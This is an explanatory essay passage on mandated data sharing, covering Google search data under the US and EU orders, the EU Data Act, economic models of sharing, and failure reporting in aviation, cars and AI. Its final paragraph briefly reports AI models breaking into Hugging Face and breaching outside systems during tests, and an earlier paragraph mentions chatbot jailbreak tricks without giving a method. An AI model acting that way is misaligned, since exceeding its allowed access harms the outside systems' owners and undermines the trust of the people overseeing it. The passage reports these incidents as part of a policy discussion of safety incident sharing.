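The two sides have also argued about how much Google may learn about its future rivals. Applicants have to explain how they plan to compete. A group of states led by Colorado wanted to keep those plans even from Google's outside lawyers, while Google wanted those lawyers to see every plan automatically. In *Order* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), Mehta adopted a compromise proposed by the Justice Department's side. Google can see the information behind a recommendation only if it believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object. Mehta worried that broader access would deter other companies from being frank with the committee.

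Google says that sharing would endanger users' privacy and discourage rivals from building their own technology. It also objects to the whole judgment, arguing that people use Google because they prefer it. The Justice Department and the states think the judgment is too weak, and in July they asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its illegal gains (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, so a final decision is unlikely before 2027.

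The evidence on search supports the critics who want to change the defaults. In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, temporarily changing the default search engine cut Google's market share much more than sharing Google's data with Bing did, although a start-up would gain more from the data than Bing would.

### Google's search data in the EU

Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Google to share search data with other search engines since March 2024. Google's first offer attracted one customer, which bought only a small sample. According to PPC Land's account of the European Commission's full decision, Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the past 13 months. This threshold removed at least 90% of distinct queries, including the rare ones that small search engines most need. The data were also 4.5 months old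 on average, and a full quarterly set cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million.

On July 16, 2026, the Commission ordered Google to improve the offer. Google now has to share queries, results, rankings and clicks in daily batches, once the data are at least seven days old. It can charge for the extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return, but not for the data's value to a rival. Each recipient can have access for up to five years.

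The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains how Google must protect the people who typed the queries. Google must remove names, internet addresses and exact times, and drop queries that are very long or contain rare terms. It must also make location and other details vague enough that each user shares them with at least 999 others. A query such as "plumber open Sunday Ghent" can stay in the data even if only one person typed it, because each of its words is common.

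One weakness of the anonymisation is that a combination of common words can still be unique, as Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* points out. Google told a newsletter in April that its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries to named users under the draft rules. The Commission then raised the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000 and removed exact times, so Google's test doesn't show how safe the final version is. Contracts address the remaining risk by forbidding recipients to identify anyone or combine the data with other records. Independent auditors check each recipient before it gets any data, again within six months, and then every year.

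Companies whose chatbots search the web can get the data too. The Commission decided that the chatbots' search function works like any other search engine, rejecting Google's argument that they are virtual assistants. A chatbot company can use the data to find better sources for its answers, but not to train a general-purpose AI model. Before releasing a model that has used the data, the company has to test whether the model reveals any of it. The rules also exclude the smallest entrants by requiring applicants to have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years in business there or more than €50 million in investment.

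Google appealed the order on September 29. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a Google executive who warned that hackers could steal the queries once they left Google's data centres, and that most of the companies receiving them would not be European. Google has also asked the court to suspend the order, according to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026). Unless the court does so, sharing has to begin in January 2027.

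| | US judgment | EU decision |
|---|---|---|
| Index data | One snapshot | None |
| Data on searches and clicks | Repeated, at intervals still to be settled | Daily, at least seven days old |
| Price | Marginal cost | Extra cost plus a reasonable return |
| Length | Six years | Up to five years for each recipient |
| Position in early December 2026 | Both sides have appealed, and Google can renew its request for a delay | Google has appealed, and sharing is due in January 2027 |

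Both orders depend on Google's cooperation, and Google has little to gain from it. Wolters Kluwer notes that a company that can only recover its costs loses almost no revenue by sharing slowly, while every month of delay protects it from competition.

### Vehicle data under the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers decide whether manufacturers share the data from their connected products with other companies. The owner of a connected car, for example, can ask the manufacturer for the car's data or have the manufacturer send the data to another company. A repair shop could use the data to diagnose a fault, and an insurer could use it to set a price.

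The Act does little to open up a self-driving company's flywheel. It covers raw and lightly processed data, such as speed and sensor readings, but not conclusions the manufacturer has drawn from them with complex software. A company that receives the data can't use them to build a competing car. Companies with special duties under the Digital Markets Act, including Alphabet, can't receive the data at all, which probably excludes Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo.

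Each car owner has to agree separately to share data with an entrant. If 1% of a manufacturer's million owners agreed, the entrant would have data from 10,000 cars, enough for a useful picture of ordinary traffic but a hundredth of what the manufacturer has. A robotaxi company usually controls its own cars, so its passengers probably have no right to share the driving data.

### When forced sharing hurts customers

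Hagiu and Wright give a reason to be careful with data-sharing mandates even when privacy is not a problem. In their model, forced sharing reduces what a firm gains by winning early customers, so the firm may offer them a smaller discount. Competition then weakens, and customers can end up worse off.

A two-period version of the model shows when this happens. Suppose the incumbent's product is worth 10 to customers after production costs, and will be worth 12 in the second period if the incumbent keeps them. Data would add 6 to the value of the entrant's product, either after the entrant has served customers for one period or immediately if the incumbent has to share its data. Value in the second period counts for 0.9 times as much as value in the first.

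| Value of the entrant's product without data | Customers' total gain without sharing | Customers' total gain with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21.7 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 15.2 |

In the first row, the entrant wins the market with or without sharing, but it only has to match the incumbent's best offer. Without sharing, the incumbent would offer up to 12.7, because keeping its customers would let it earn a profit of 3 in the second period (10 + 0.9 × 3). With sharing, the entrant's product is worth 15 from the start. The incumbent can no longer win in the second period, so it offers only 10, and the entrant keeps the benefit of its better product.

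In the second row, the incumbent wins with or without sharing, but sharing makes a weak rival a serious competitor. Sharing is therefore most likely to help customers when the incumbent is far ahead, and most likely to hurt them when the firms would have competed fiercely without it. Google's lead over other search engines looks more like the second row. Its search engine is also free, so users have no discount to lose. The objection is stronger for robotaxi rides or paid chatbots, where customers do pay.

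*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar problem with openness mandates. The mandate it analyzes covers the information and tools a developer publishes about its AI model, not user data, but it also removes a reason to treat early customers well.

In the first of two periods, an incumbent developer sets a licence fee and decides how much to publish. Another company, the deployer, adapts the model for its own product. The more people use that product, the more the deployer learns about working with this model, a form of within-user learning. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model. Publishing more makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt in the first period, but also makes it easier for the deployer to switch to the entrant's model in the second.

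If the deployer learns a lot from experience, the incumbent charges a low fee at first so that the deployer will use the model heavily and stay. A rule requiring full openness can make the entrant so attractive that the incumbent stops trying to keep the deployer and instead raises its fee to earn what it can in the first period. For example, if openness saves the deployer $1 per user but the fee rises by $3, the deployer pays $2 more per user and invests less in adapting the model.

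Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the loss in the first period exceeds the gain from easier switching in the second. The trap arises only when learning is strong and tied to one model. Outside the trap, full openness leaves society at least as well off. The trap can disappear if the deployer can apply its experience to the entrant's model, because the incumbent then finds it harder to keep the deployer.

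### What shared product data do to safety

Nobody has measured how either order against Google affects safety, because sharing on the new terms has not begun. The likely effect depends on which companies gain customers and what the data contain.

Suppose a careful leader causes one unit of harm per million uses and a careless entrant causes three. In a market with 100 million uses, total harm is 120 units if the entrant has 10% of the market. If data sharing raises the entrant's market share to 30%, total harm rises to 160. If the mandate also requires the entrant to adopt safeguards that halve its rate of harm, the total falls to 115. A mandate can therefore reduce a careful leader's market share and still improve safety, but only if it also changes how the entrant behaves.

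Under the EU decision, a chatbot company that wants Google's data has to protect privacy by accepting audits, keeping the data separate and testing its models for leaks. These licence terms spread a safety practice, much as a large customer's contract can. But the auditors don't check whether the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or encourages delusions, so a company can pass with weak safeguards against such harms. Regulators could add conditions that cover them, though Google would then have another reason to turn applicants away.

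Entrants may also be more careful than the leader. The Commission hopes that sharing will help search engines that collect less data about their users. These engines would be using records of other people's searches to compete on privacy, which is awkward but may still be worthwhile if the anonymisation works. Better search results could also make chatbots safer by giving them more accurate sources.

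An entrant can learn little about failures from search data. A click record may show that someone left a page after three seconds, but not that someone followed bad advice and became ill. The privacy rules also remove rare terms, which will sometimes include the name of an unusual drug or a new fraud. Stronger privacy protection therefore removes more information about rare cases, where a leader's experience is most valuable for safety.

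For self-driving cars, sharing descriptions of failures may be more useful than sharing raw data. Waymo has probably met many rare hazards that a newer company has not. Its raw recordings would be hard to use in a car with different sensors, but a rival could recreate a hazard in its own simulator from a good description. If Waymo had to share these descriptions, it would lose part of its lead in safety but give up almost none of its data on ordinary driving.

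### How US aviation shares failures

US airlines began systematically sharing reports of failures after a crash that a warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

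In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses. NASA runs it because people might not confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn the FAA and airlines about urgent hazards, and put reports in a public database.

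The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents and crimes. Someone who broke a rule by mistake can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days. The FAA can still act on evidence it gets elsewhere.

Since 2007, airlines have pooled data from flight recorders and staff reports in a programme run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Each airline can compare its record with the industry average but can't see which competitor had which problem. If a warning sign appears once in 250,000 flights, an airline with 500,000 flights a year will see it about twice a year and may dismiss it. Twenty such airlines pooling their data will see it about 40 times.

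A joint team of airlines, manufacturers and government officials reported that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Shared data helped the team choose its safety measures, but aircraft, training and warning systems also improved, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from data sharing.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016), a statistical study of US airlines from 1990 to 2007, provides better evidence. It found that airlines became safer after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also learned from near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not from those without a clear warning. This supports the idea that companies can learn from failures they have not had, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the reporting system from that of news coverage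 and official investigations.

Pooled data also don't improve safety unless someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then found records of 15,214 earlier occasions, over about three years, when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there, including 85 when they had come very close.

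### Failure reports for cars and AI models

The rules for self-driving cars and AI models copy parts of this system, but none combines near misses, wide sharing and protection from blame.

| System | What it collects | Who sees it | Protection for those who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation reporting system | Voluntary reports, including near misses | Anyone, once NASA has removed names | Usually no penalty for honest mistakes |
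| US federal reports on self-driving cars | Certain crashes | The public, with company names | None |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Investigations by official inspectors | The public, through inspectors' reports | Inspectors look for causes and don't assign blame |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents at AI developers | State officials, with an anonymised public summary from 2027 | Exempt from public-records requests |
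| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary reports of weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities | Member companies | Confidentiality agreement |

Federal crash reports let self-driving companies learn from one another's collisions, but the reports omit most failures that don't cause a crash. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, and rivals learned of the problem from police citations, news coverage and a recall. If companies had to report every such event publicly and by name, they would have less reason to look for them, and cautious companies could look less safe, as they did under California's disengagement counts.

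Carmakers already have a data pool closer to aviation's. MITRE also runs this one, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety agency that combines police crash records with data on which cars have driver-assistance features. A 2025 analysis covered 98 million vehicles and found that automatic emergency braking prevented 46% of front-to-rear crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. No single manufacturer could have produced these figures, though they measure the effect of the brakes rather than of data sharing. The partnership shows that rivals will pool safety data when a trusted third party keeps each company's results confidential.

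Robotaxi companies may be less willing than airlines to share safety data. A plane crash can make people afraid to fly with any airline, so each airline benefits if the others are safe. A serious robotaxi crash can hurt the whole industry too, but when Cruise lost its permits, Waymo lost its main rival in San Francisco. A company in Waymo's position has less reason than an airline to help a struggling competitor unless the law requires it.

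For AI developers, a report of a failure can also help someone cause it again. An airline can safely publish that its pilots misread a chart, but a developer that publishes a trick for getting weapons advice from its chatbot gives attackers something to try on every other chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, therefore shares such information privately. Its members are mostly the largest developers, so the warnings may never reach the small companies that have the least experience of misuse.

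The state laws apply to even fewer companies, and they mainly cover serious incidents rather than near misses. California's anonymised summary may show how often incidents occur, but a rival will need technical details to fix the same fault in its own model. A regulator could send those details confidentially to every developer whose model might have the fault, whatever its revenue, and promise not to base a fine on a report that a developer files promptly.

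No one has measured the effect of incident sharing among AI developers. The closest thing to evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic later found that its own models had breached outside systems during tests. If OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic to check, then one company's disclosure led another to find a fault in its own safeguards, without either sharing training data.
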